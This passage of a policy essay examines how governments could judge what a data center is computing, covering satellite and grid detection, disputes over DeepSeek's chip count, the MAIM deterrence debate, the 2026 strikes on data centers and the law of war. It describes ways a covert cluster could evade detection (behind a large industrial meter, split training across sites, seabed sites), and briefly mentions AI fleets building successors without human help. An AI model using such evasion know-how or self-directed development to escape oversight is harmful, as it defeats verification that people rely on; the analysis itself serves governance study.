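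These three cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because they are famous for having gone wrong and their consequences were too public to hide. Tenet said that the embassy was the only target the CIA itself had proposed in a campaign that struck about 900, so the agency was wrong in its one attempt, while NATO's error rate across the campaign was much lower. For Iran, one school among 5,500 targets would be about 0.02 percent, but that is a minimum, since a missile that hits an empty warehouse listed as a barracks seldom leads to an inquiry. Bulk wartime targeting is also a poor guide to a single deliberate strike on a secret program. The closest comparisons to such a strike are al-Shifa, Osirak and al-Kibar, which are too few to yield a percentage and leave out every site that a government suspected, checked and decided not to attack.

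## What outsiders can and cannot tell about a data center

An attacker with the right address and recent photographs would avoid the mistakes made at Belgrade and Minab, but would still have to judge what the machines inside were doing. Outsiders can usually find a very large data center and estimate its power to within a factor of two. They know less about its chips and least about its workload. Most published estimates come from researchers who use commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. Intelligence agencies have better cameras and can recruit spies, but they don't publish how often they are right about data centers.

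### Measuring a site from above

Epoch AI builds a public database of AI data centers from such sources. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covered about 46 percent of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, up from roughly 15 percent a year earlier. The true 2026 share could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent.

To tell an AI data center from a warehouse or factory, the researchers look for three things together: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They then work out the site's computing power from its cooling, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A statistical model, which Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its size and the number and width of its fans. The calculation is

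power of the computing equipment = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Dividing the result by the power that each chip and its share of the server need gives a number of chips. Researchers usually convert this to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would match the site's performance.

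At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit document gave a water flow that implied almost exactly the same figure. Product specifications suggest that the method could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI had reference values, its estimates fell between 77 and 118 percent of them. Those checks somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI had used the reference values to adjust its model.

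Larger errors come from misreading the equipment. Epoch AI once calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin could handle 1.5 gigawatts, because its researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They caught the mistake because the figure was absurd for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers are easy to underestimate, because they have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Analysts often have to guess the type of chip too. Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying a few months earlier, so an analyst who misidentified the owner would probably get the chips wrong as well.

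Satellite images are especially useful for checking companies' claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, whose developer, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. A government that relied on the press release would have made a wrong-stage error, believing the site was months more advanced than it was.

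Once a building is finished, images reveal much less. Parked cars show that staff are probably there, but not what they are doing. Thermal images can show whether the machines are on. SynMax, a company that sells monitoring services, flew a thermal camera over a 50-megawatt hall at a data center in Vineland that was due to start up in October 2025. The rooftop cooling units were installed but cold, so the hall was not yet running. A warm roof would have shown that the hall was running, but not what its computers were being used for. Drone flights also need access to the airspace, which a rival government would refuse.

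### How small a site can hide

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the cooling equipment that AI data centers of different sizes would need and identifies the kinds of ordinary buildings that have the same equipment.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Ordinary buildings that look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few, because buildings this small rarely have cooling towers |
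| 1,000 | about 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices |
| 100 | about 0.1 megawatts | Small outdoor condensers beside a shipping container | 43 percent of US commercial buildings have units of this kind |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. The threshold rests on one small test of a classifier by Joshua Clymer. The classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study can't settle how small a site agencies could find. Finding every large data center also doesn't show how many factories the classifier would flag by mistake, which is the more dangerous error for a government choosing targets.

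These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a seabed cluster of 100,000 is feasible but very hard to maintain. Satellites would be much more likely to detect its construction, by watching cable-laying ships and fabrication yards, than to find the finished site.

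An electric utility can find much smaller sites, because it meters its customers. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall 2026) examines whether the United States could detect clusters of as few as 16 H100s under a future treaty. Such a cluster would draw about 26 kilowatts with its cooling, as much as 20 households use, and would run day and night. Most businesses close at night, so their average demand is about half their peak. Of 796 metered buildings with average demand above 50 kilowatts, only six averaged more than 90 percent of their peak in a typical month. Utilities have searched for loads of this size before. The power company in British Columbia cut electricity thefts by cannabis growers, whose sites drew an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts each, by more than 80 percent.

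An evader could put the cluster behind the meter of a much larger customer, such as a steel mill. Parshall's method cannot detect that directly, but it narrows the search, because only about 50 American industrial sites use enough power to hide a cluster of 20,000 H100s. To find at least one site in a network of small hidden clusters, inspectors would in many scenarios need roughly 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the American workplace safety agency makes now.

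All this applies to a country examining its own grid. A foreign government would have to get the data by treaty or steal it, and even then a steady load would only make a building a candidate. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals also use power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten note that American officials had identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites by 2024, some as large as 500 megawatts.

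### Chips, cables and people

Sales records are the best guide to how many chips a company or country has. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the rest, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of small companies and unknown owners. Researchers could probably trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips aren't necessarily hidden, because dealers hold stock and small firms don't announce purchases.

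Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that uses customs records to estimate where AI chips are, but those records don't accurately account for smuggled chips. In Leong (2026), *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, a journalist at the technology news outlet The Information discusses an alleged pipeline of Nvidia chips into China and a $7.5 billion gap in the accounting that points to other intermediaries. At an assumed price of $40,000 a chip, that would be nearly 190,000 chips, enough for a very large cluster or hundreds of small ones.

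Secrecy about who is buying or building is weak evidence of a covert project. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that ordinary American developers hide behind holding companies for as long as they can, and gives Meta's Wildcat LLC as an example. The developers presumably want to keep land prices down and local opponents uninformed.

Network traffic might help distinguish workloads. A chatbot service exchanges data with its users all day, while a training run inside one building keeps most of its traffic on the internal network. But a site with little outside traffic could also be simulating the weather or processing a company's own records, and encryption would normally hide the content of the traffic. There is little public evidence on how well such monitoring works. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists cyber operations and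 communications surveillance as ways to find AI compute but gives no error rates, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how small a site signals intelligence could find.

Staff movements are ambiguous evidence of what a data center is computing, because technicians do similar jobs whatever the chips are running, and the researchers who direct a training run can work from another city. A group of well-known AI researchers leaving a company for a military institute would be a better sign, but they might be going to teach or to work on logistics.

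Outsiders can sometimes infer which chips a developer used from its published research. The Chinese delivery company Meituan disclosed that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, each with less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, used the memory limit to rule out Huawei's newer chips and infer that Meituan had probably used the older Ascend 910B or something like it. This inference relies on Meituan's own account, and most developers disclose less. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, examined its 4,000 most popular models in May 2026 and found that developers seldom named their training hardware. A developer's failure to name its hardware is therefore weak evidence that it is hiding something.

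Only a person inside, or a hacker who has broken into the owner's computers, is likely to learn what a cluster is actually running. An engineer could name the customer, and the software that assigns jobs to chips would list those jobs. But insiders can be wrong or dishonest, as Curveball was, and a hacker could find records that the owner planted. Such access is also easier to get in some countries than in others. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that Chinese spies have an easier task in America's loosely guarded laboratories than American spies have in China.

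### One hall, many workloads

A data center's heat output and electricity use depend on how many chips are running and how hard they work, regardless of whether they are training a chatbot, answering customers, modeling proteins or designing a missile. An analyst can therefore estimate a building's capacity from its cooling fans but cannot tell what the chips are being used for.

Outsiders can't always tell who uses a data center, even a well-known one. Rental deals between AI companies and cloud companies are often secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and marks its user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". In China, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. It lists Huawei as the owner of the chips but names no user.

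Kimpson and colleagues showed in simulation that a power meter could help separate training from inference, and Parshall thinks the difference is visible further up the grid. But developers increasingly use inference to improve models. After the initial training, they have the model generate many possible answers, then they score the answers and use the results to adjust the model. Cunningham explains that most of this work is running the model repeatedly, which needs much the same hardware as serving customers. An analyst who correctly identified the workload as inference might still not know whether the owner was selling a product or making a stronger model.

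Developers can also split training among sites. Chips normally need to pool their results constantly, but in a method called DiLoCo, separate clusters each train their own copy of the model and exchange updates only occasionally. Parshall calculates that this adds little to the total computing needed unless there are many clusters with little memory and slow connections. He estimates that 20,000 H100s could complete a very large training run, of 10²⁷ calculations, in two years. At a single site they would draw 32 megawatts, and satellite images would probably reveal the site. If they were spread across smaller sites, each building might look like an ordinary business, and destroying one would stop only part of the work.

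Better algorithms also weaken the link between compute and capability. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but uses only about 48 billion of them at a time. Cunningham estimates that training it took about 10²⁵ calculations, and that it would have taken 33 times as many if every parameter had been active. Using the same reasoning, he estimates that Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, took roughly a quarter of the 10²⁶ calculations that a 2023 American executive order set as its reporting threshold. Kimi's developer has not disclosed how much training data it used, so Cunningham assumed the same amount as LongCat. Even this rough estimate shows how hard it is to infer a model's strength from the size of the cluster that trained it.

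### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

There has been a long public argument about the Chinese company DeepSeek's compute. According to TechDator, DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 GPUs over two months for about $6 million. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. Early in 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI and later a co-author of the MAIM proposal, said DeepSeek had "about fifty thousand H100s", a chip that American law barred from China. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek's Breakthrough Is "Fully" Compliant With US Export Restrictions* reports his claim and Nvidia's denial that any rules had been broken.

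By June, The Information had also arrived at 50,000 chips, but with a different mix of about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China (SiliconANGLE, 2025). That total is about 24 times DeepSeek's figure of 2,048, but both could be true because DeepSeek's figure covers one model's training run and the larger one covers its whole fleet. Developers also need chips for experiments, smaller test models and serving customers, and Cunningham estimates that a final training run may take a fifth or less of a program's computing.

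In December 2025 The Information reported that smugglers had installed Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in data centers in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited for inspections to finish, then dismantled them and shipped them to China for DeepSeek. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) also covered the story. Nvidia told Bloomberg it had no evidence of these "phantom data centers", according to The Decoder. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that in January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, cited company records showing that Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s. This supports DeepSeek's account of which chips it used for its earlier R1 model, but not its account of how many it had.

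A senior American official went further in February, saying in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwells, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia, and would remove technical signs that might reveal the use of American chips. The official may have had good intelligence. But if DeepSeek released a model without such signs, their absence could not count against the claim, because the official had already predicted it. American analysts had reasoned the same way when satellites failed to find Iraq's mobile weapons plants.

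In April DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model and said it had optimized it for Huawei's chips. Reuters later reported that Huawei's chips had done some of the training. Cunningham points out that "training" covers several stages and that Huawei did not specify which one.

The most detailed evidence so far is a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and potential investors, which spread on Chinese social media in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is authentic (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*). A Bloomberg story in Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek then paused its fundraising, partly because Liang was frustrated by the coverage of his remarks. This suggests that at least some of the transcript is genuine.

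DeepSeek's CEO, Liang, puts the company's compute at the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two, according to *DeepSeek CEO Believes NVIDIA Is Now "Digging Its Own Grave"* (Saleem, 2026). He says that training a model as big as the largest American ones would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's. DeepSeek believes it has achieved results comparable to those of leading American companies with about a twentieth of their compute, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

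If most of those chips were new in May, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 H100s before then. That seems inconsistent with the inventory The Information described in 2025, which included 10,000 actual H100s and 10,000 H800s. Perhaps the earlier count was too high, or the chips belonged to High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang also founded. Liang might also have left out rented or banned hardware. He had reasons to give a low number, since he was asking for money to buy chips and it would have been reckless to boast of smuggled ones. But misleading investors would also have been risky.

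Comparing different types of chips adds more uncertainty. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allotted about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham finds that this four-to-one ratio is reasonable for inference, but that the ratio for training is eight or ten to one, which would make the same chips equal to only 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's. An analyst who knew the exact number of chips would therefore still need to know the workload to estimate their compute.

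The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang expected Huawei to begin delivering chips for training as early as the fourth quarter, which implies that DeepSeek had relied mainly on Nvidia for training. Cunningham reaches a similar view. A foreign government could therefore tell roughly which chips DeepSeek used, but public claims about how many it had still conflicted in December 2026. A government that planned to act once a rival passed 30,000 chips would have reached opposite decisions about DeepSeek depending on whose figure it believed.

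### What one sign is worth

These numbers are invented. Suppose a government watches 200 large data centers, 2 of which are covert military projects. It knows of a sign, perhaps an unexplained purchase of chips through a middleman, that appears at 90 percent of covert sites and 10 percent of the others.

| | Covert sites | Innocent sites | Chance that a site in this group is covert |
|---|---|---|---|
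| All sites | 2 | 198 | 1 percent |
| Sites with the sign | 1.8 | 19.8 | 8 percent |
| Sites with a second, independent sign as well | 1.62 | 1.98 | 45 percent |

The sign is nine times as common at covert sites as at innocent ones, but there are 99 innocent sites for every covert one, so a flagged site has about an 8 percent chance of being covert. If the government attacked every flagged site, it would hit about 20 innocent data centers along with 2 covert ones. A second, independent sign of equal strength raises the chance to 45 percent. Another report from the same informant, or another photograph of the same roof, may leave it at 8 percent, because it may share the first one's error.

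Two signs can also come from different sources without being independent. Heavy cooling and a heavy electrical load both follow from having many chips, so an innocent site with one will usually have the other. If 80 percent of the innocent sites that show the first sign also show the second, finding the second sign raises the chance only from 8 to about 9 percent. If an agency reports that satellite images and power records agree, the agreement therefore adds little evidence beyond what either source provides alone.

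The result also depends on the base rate. With 20 covert projects among the 200 sites, a site flagged by a single sign would have a 50 percent chance of being covert. With 2 among 1,000, the chance would be below 2 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, so there are probably more than 200 candidates. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so many large clusters have ordinary explanations.

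An agency usually investigates a site because of a tip, and a site with a credible tip against it starts at better odds than 1 in 100. The agency can start from those better odds, provided it doesn't count the tip again when it adds up the other evidence. To get from 1 in 100 to 90 percent with a single sign, it would need one that appears at only about one innocent site in a thousand. Photographs from inside the reactor building at al-Kibar were evidence of close to that strength. For a data center, comparable evidence would more likely come from a contract, a list of running jobs or a well-placed employee, unless the owner agreed to let inspectors or devices on the chips check the work.

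### Is progress itself observable?

Deterrence by threat of sabotage, as MAIM proposes, depends on governments being able to tell how far a rival's AI development has progressed. Arnold argues that they can't tell well enough, because what he calls the "big three" observables (compute, chips and data centers) are unreliable guides to progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and activate plans for sabotage when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud service. Or it might miss a new model design that puts a rival ahead.

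Arnold proposes that agencies also track new algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning efficiently from data. These leave few physical traces. He adds that a breakthrough could come faster than analysts can interpret it, and that a rival's work might be spread over many laboratories. Spying closely enough to follow that work could look like theft or preparation for an attack.

His main example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised American officials in January 2025 by matching expensive American models at much lower cost. The chip dispute makes that example less clear than he suggests. If DeepSeek really had 50,000 chips, officials had also undercounted its compute, and R1 would be weaker evidence that hardware is unimportant. The LongCat and Kimi estimates support him better, since they show how much a model's design can reduce the computing it needs. Compute still matters, and Liang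 himself identified it as DeepSeek's biggest gap with the United States. Knowing a developer's compute helps in judging what it could attempt, but is poor evidence of what it has achieved.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but deny that MAIM creates this risk. They argue that governments would spy on rivals' AI projects and prepare to disrupt them even without MAIM, because a rival with sole control of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could dominate everyone else. In their view, MAIM would reduce the danger by adding talks about red lines, gradual steps of escalation, and agreed ways to check what data centers are doing. They also expect the final stage, in which AI systems design their successors without human help, to take months or years, long enough for others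 to notice and respond.

This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, since a government without such a doctrine could misread a chip purchase just as badly. It is a weaker answer to Arnold's point about what outsiders can see, because agreed checks need the owner's cooperation, and a rival racing for dominance would be the least likely to grant it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that data centers for advanced AI are too big and hot to hide easily underground. That is true of the largest sites, and it makes them easier to find and hit, but it doesn't reveal what they are doing. The activity Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter is a fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation on their own, which could run on the same chips and in the same building as a commercial coding service and draw about as much power.

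## The 2026 attacks on data centers in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia

In 2026 Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine hit data centers with drones or missiles. Governments had attacked one another's data centers with malicious code for years, but such strikes had been very rare, although Microsoft reported that Russia aimed a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data center early in its 2022 invasion. The 2026 attacks are the closest precedent for a strike on a suspected AI facility, because some of the buildings were running AI. But every target that reporters have identified was a publicly known site, so the attackers did not have to find a hidden project. They were also already at war, and mostly seem to have wanted economic damage or revenge.

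The fullest accounts of the three campaigns are CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026), and the Associated Press's *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

| Target | What the attacker said about it | What reporters found | Who lost service |
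|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, from March 1 | Amazon serves US military intelligence | Amazon has Pentagon contracts, but no public evidence places military work in these buildings | Banks and other businesses in the Gulf |
| Hosting and internet companies in Kyiv, from September 23 | They handle intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces | Commercial providers; Ukrainian officials saw no harm to military communications | About 100,000 households and several television channels |
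| Three Yandex sites in Russia, October 8, 9 and 11 | One was Yandex's largest data center | Cloud services and AI training | Users of payments, taxis, online shops and court databases |
| Sberbank site at Balakovo, Russia, October 14 | It was next after Yandex | An unfinished building, perhaps partly in use | Nobody, according to Sberbank |

On October 18, Ukraine also struck a St. Petersburg data center serving VKontakte, Russia's equivalent of Facebook. That appears to be the most recent attack.

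### Amazon and the Pentagon

The first attacks came the day after the American and Israeli bombing of Iran began, when Iranian drones set fire to two sites in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that Iran also damaged an AWS site in Bahrain in March, and that water from the fire-suppression systems added to the destruction. CNN dates the first Bahrain attack to April 30 instead. In September AWS concluded that it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites, though most customers had recovered from backups or copies elsewhere.

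On July 21 Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again. The Revolutionary Guards called the target Amazon's central data infrastructure there, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), and satellite images showed extensive damage. Iran said on Telegram that it had hit the site because Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Amazon does work for the American military, sharing a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) notes that Claude, the model American forces used in targeting, runs on AWS, and argues that Washington had made the Gulf's data centers dual-use.

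Neither fact shows that the American military was using these buildings. AWS rents out computers in dozens of regions and runs isolated ones inside the United States for classified government work. Some military data may still have passed through the Gulf. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that data centers "don't carry a sticker" announcing military data and can hold it alongside commercial records. But Iran's public case rested on who Amazon's customers were, and a government that infers one building's workload from a company's contracts can easily pick the wrong building.

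The United States attacked an Iranian data center too. CNN does not name it or report what American officials thought it did.

### Internet providers in Kyiv

Russia's Defense Ministry said on September 26 that it was striking Ukrainian data centers because they "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026). The next day the ministry posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!" The post suggests that cutting civilians off from the internet was at least part of the aim.

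Russia hit ordinary companies. On September 23 its forces damaged data centers used by the providers UTELS and Pavutyna, along with an exchange that carried internet traffic for customers in Kyiv, Vinnytsia and the Khmelnytskyi region. Overnight they destroyed a data center that housed servers of the hosting company MiroHost. Datagroup kept its services running from backup sites after a strike on September 25. Cosmonova, hit that day or the next, had to shut down its data center, which took television channels off the air. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) cites at least three deaths and seven injuries in the Kyiv district struck on September 25.

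Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads a Ukrainian parliamentary subcommittee on cybersecurity, said the authorities had seen no evidence of damage to military communications or government networks, though a Ukrainian official would have reason to say this whether or not it was true. Even if he was right, the armed forces might have used the sites and switched to others, because Ukraine's internet is spread across thousands of providers. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, concluded that Russia was trying to damage Ukraine's economy. Some military traffic probably crosses commercial networks in a country at war, but the ministry's statement included no evidence about any particular site.

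On September 28 a strike set fire to a National Academy of Sciences building in Kyiv, killing one person. The intended target is unclear, but Russia may have been aiming at a nearby office of the telecom company Ukrtelecom.

### A data center inside a machine-tool plant

Ukraine's first strike on a Russian data center hit one that Yandex, often called Russia's Google, runs in part of the Sasta machine-tool plant in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. Britain sanctioned the plant in 2024 over its involvement with Russia's defense sector. Antoniuk (2026), in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, reported that day that it was unclear whether Ukraine had aimed at the data center, the plant or both. The next two strikes, on Yandex sites in Kaluga and Vladimir, make the data center the likelier target. An observer who knew only of the first strike could reasonably have concluded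 that Ukraine was bombing an arms supplier.

Yandex used the data center to store files and rent servers to other companies. The site also held two of Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, which train neural networks. Yandex had used its supercomputers to train its language model, YandexGPT, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations counts two of the three Yandex sites as serving both cloud customers and AI.

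Yandex's cloud customers had problems the same day. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* lists Russian Railways, T-Bank, the phone company MegaFon and the classified-ads site Avito among those affected. Some of the problems may have come from Yandex's attempts to shift work to its other sites. Benson's *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026) reports that three days later the company had lost all of its Sasovo and Vladimir sites and part of its Kaluga site. Courts postponed hearings because they could not reach their databases. By November 10 Yandex had restored about 97 percent of the affected customer data and given up the rest as lost. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) adds that the sites hit in October held roughly 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity and that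 full repairs could take six months.

The effect on AI is much harder to establish. Yandex has not disclosed whether the supercomputers survived. Satellite images show serious damage to the buildings, and fire and soot may well have ruined the chips, American-designed Nvidia A100s that Russia would struggle to replace under sanctions. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads an internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race". Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, expects almost no effect on the global race because Russia was already so far behind. He cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that the gap is three to five years, while Sberbank puts it at nine months at most. Outsiders can't agree on what burned at a well-known site, so an attacker could hardly be sure that it had stopped a secret training run.

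### Balakovo, an unfinished site

Outsiders knew the owner and address of the Sberbank site but disagreed about how complete it was. Russian state media had reported in 2024 that it would host the country's biggest supercomputer from 2027, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026) describes a building under construction, planned for about 120,000 servers and due to be finished in early 2027. A Ukrainian news digest, h.ua's *Українські дрони вночі 14 жовтня вдарили по дата-центру «Сбербанку» в Балаково* (2026), reports that the site was already partly running, would not be complete until 2030 and was meant to host a platform for government services.

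Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that makes the drones, claimed the strike, joking that Sberbank had taken over the baton from Yandex. The attack killed one person, damaged homes and hit a hangar of unknown purpose about 200 meters from the data center. Sberbank reported that all its services were working normally. A simple explanation is that little was running there yet, but some Russian commentators took the report as proof that the bank protected its data centers better than Yandex did.

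### Did the strikes silence Russian bots?

After the attacks on the Yandex sites, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, suggested that the strikes had reduced the activity of bots, the automated accounts Russia uses to spread propaganda on social media. This is the most popular claim about what the sites did. *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (Collins, 2026) reported the fall as fact in its headline. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that others soon disputed it.

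Even if automated posting did fall, that would be weak evidence that Yandex hosted a propaganda operation. One of the services that went down after the Sasovo strike was Postmypost, which businesses use to schedule social media posts. If thousands of shops and restaurants stopped posting at once, a crude count of automated activity would fall much as it would if a propaganda office had lost its servers. Testing the claim would require comparing the activity of accounts already known to be Russian bots with that of other accounts on Yandex's servers, before and after October 8. It is dangerous for an attacker to accept such a claim untested, because it seems to confirm after the fact that the target was military.

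### The law on dual-use and doubtful targets

The main rules are in Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. An attacker may aim only at military objectives. An object counts as one only if, by its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

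The treaty has no separate category for dual-use objects. If an army uses part of a data center and the building passes both tests, it is a military objective even if most of its customers are civilians. The attacker must still take precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Most of the harm from a strike on a cloud company is indirect, such as lost payments or hospital records, and lawyers disagree about how much of it that calculation should include.

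Article 52 also requires an attacker who doubts whether an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" is contributing to military action to presume that it is not. The treaty's examples are places of worship, homes and schools, but a commercial data center plausibly qualifies. The presumption matters most for a claim like Iran's, because a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon leaves real doubt about what a building in Bahrain was doing. However, the article does not define how much doubt is enough, and an attacker who is sincerely but wrongly sure of its intelligence will not think the presumption applies.

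| State | Position on Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|
| Russia, Ukraine | Bound; the Soviet Union ratified in 1989 and Ukraine in 1990 |
| UAE, Bahrain | Bound |
| United States, Iran | Signed in 1977 but never ratified |
| Israel | Never signed |

The treaty therefore governs the war between Russia and Ukraine but not the one between Iran and the United States. Most governments accept the two-part test as customary law, which binds every state, including Iran and the United States. It is less settled whether the presumption in case of doubt is also customary. The Pentagon rejected that presumption for years, then revised its law of war manual in 2023 to tell commanders to presume that objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

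The treaty forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so neither Russia nor Ukraine can justify hitting a civilian data center by pointing out that the other side did it first. Most states also do not accept that an industry becomes a target merely because its earnings help pay for a war. The United States, however, holds that it may attack economic objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight.

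A peacetime strike on a suspected AI facility would first have to be lawful under the UN Charter's ban on using force, which the Security Council found Israel had violated by bombing the Osirak reactor. During a war, the attacker might have to rely on the word "purpose" in Article 52, which lawyers read as intended future use. It would then need evidence of how the owner planned to use a model that might not exist yet.

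### Who answered whom

Iran struck Amazon in response to the American and Israeli air war, and the United States hit an Iranian data center in return. *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed* (Williams, 2026) reports that Iran also presented the July attack in Bahrain as a response to American attacks on civilian infrastructure at Darkhovin, in southwestern Iran. If the claim that Amazon served American intelligence is false, evidence from inside the building could disprove it, but such evidence would not affect the Darkhovin justification, which did not depend on any claim about the building.

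Ukraine's attacks followed a similar pattern. By the time Ukrainian drones reached Sasovo, Russia had damaged or destroyed the data centers of at least eight companies, and Kyiv said it was retaliating. Hours after the first strike, Andriy Kovalenko, a former Ukrainian security official, wrote that "two can play that game". The attacks spread within days because data centers are easy to hit. They are large, fixed and full of fragile equipment, so a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage. Yandex had rehearsed the loss of one data center, but within four days it lost the use of all or part of three.

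Threats have affected even sites that have not been hit. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites owned by Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. Iran has also threatened the Stargate UAE campus, a planned 5-gigawatt AI complex in Abu Dhabi whose partners include OpenAI. In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising the plan. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. Insurers have raised their prices, and some will not cover certain sites.

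Data center owners are responding to the attacks in ways that will make it harder to judge what a data center is used for. Ukraine is moving equipment underground and abroad. Russian companies are looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*, and Meduza thinks Yandex may spread its servers across smaller buildings. These are sensible precautions for a bank or a search engine, but to a foreign intelligence agency, a company that takes them would look much like one hiding an AI project.

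## Experiments on confirmation bias and on the methods meant to reduce it

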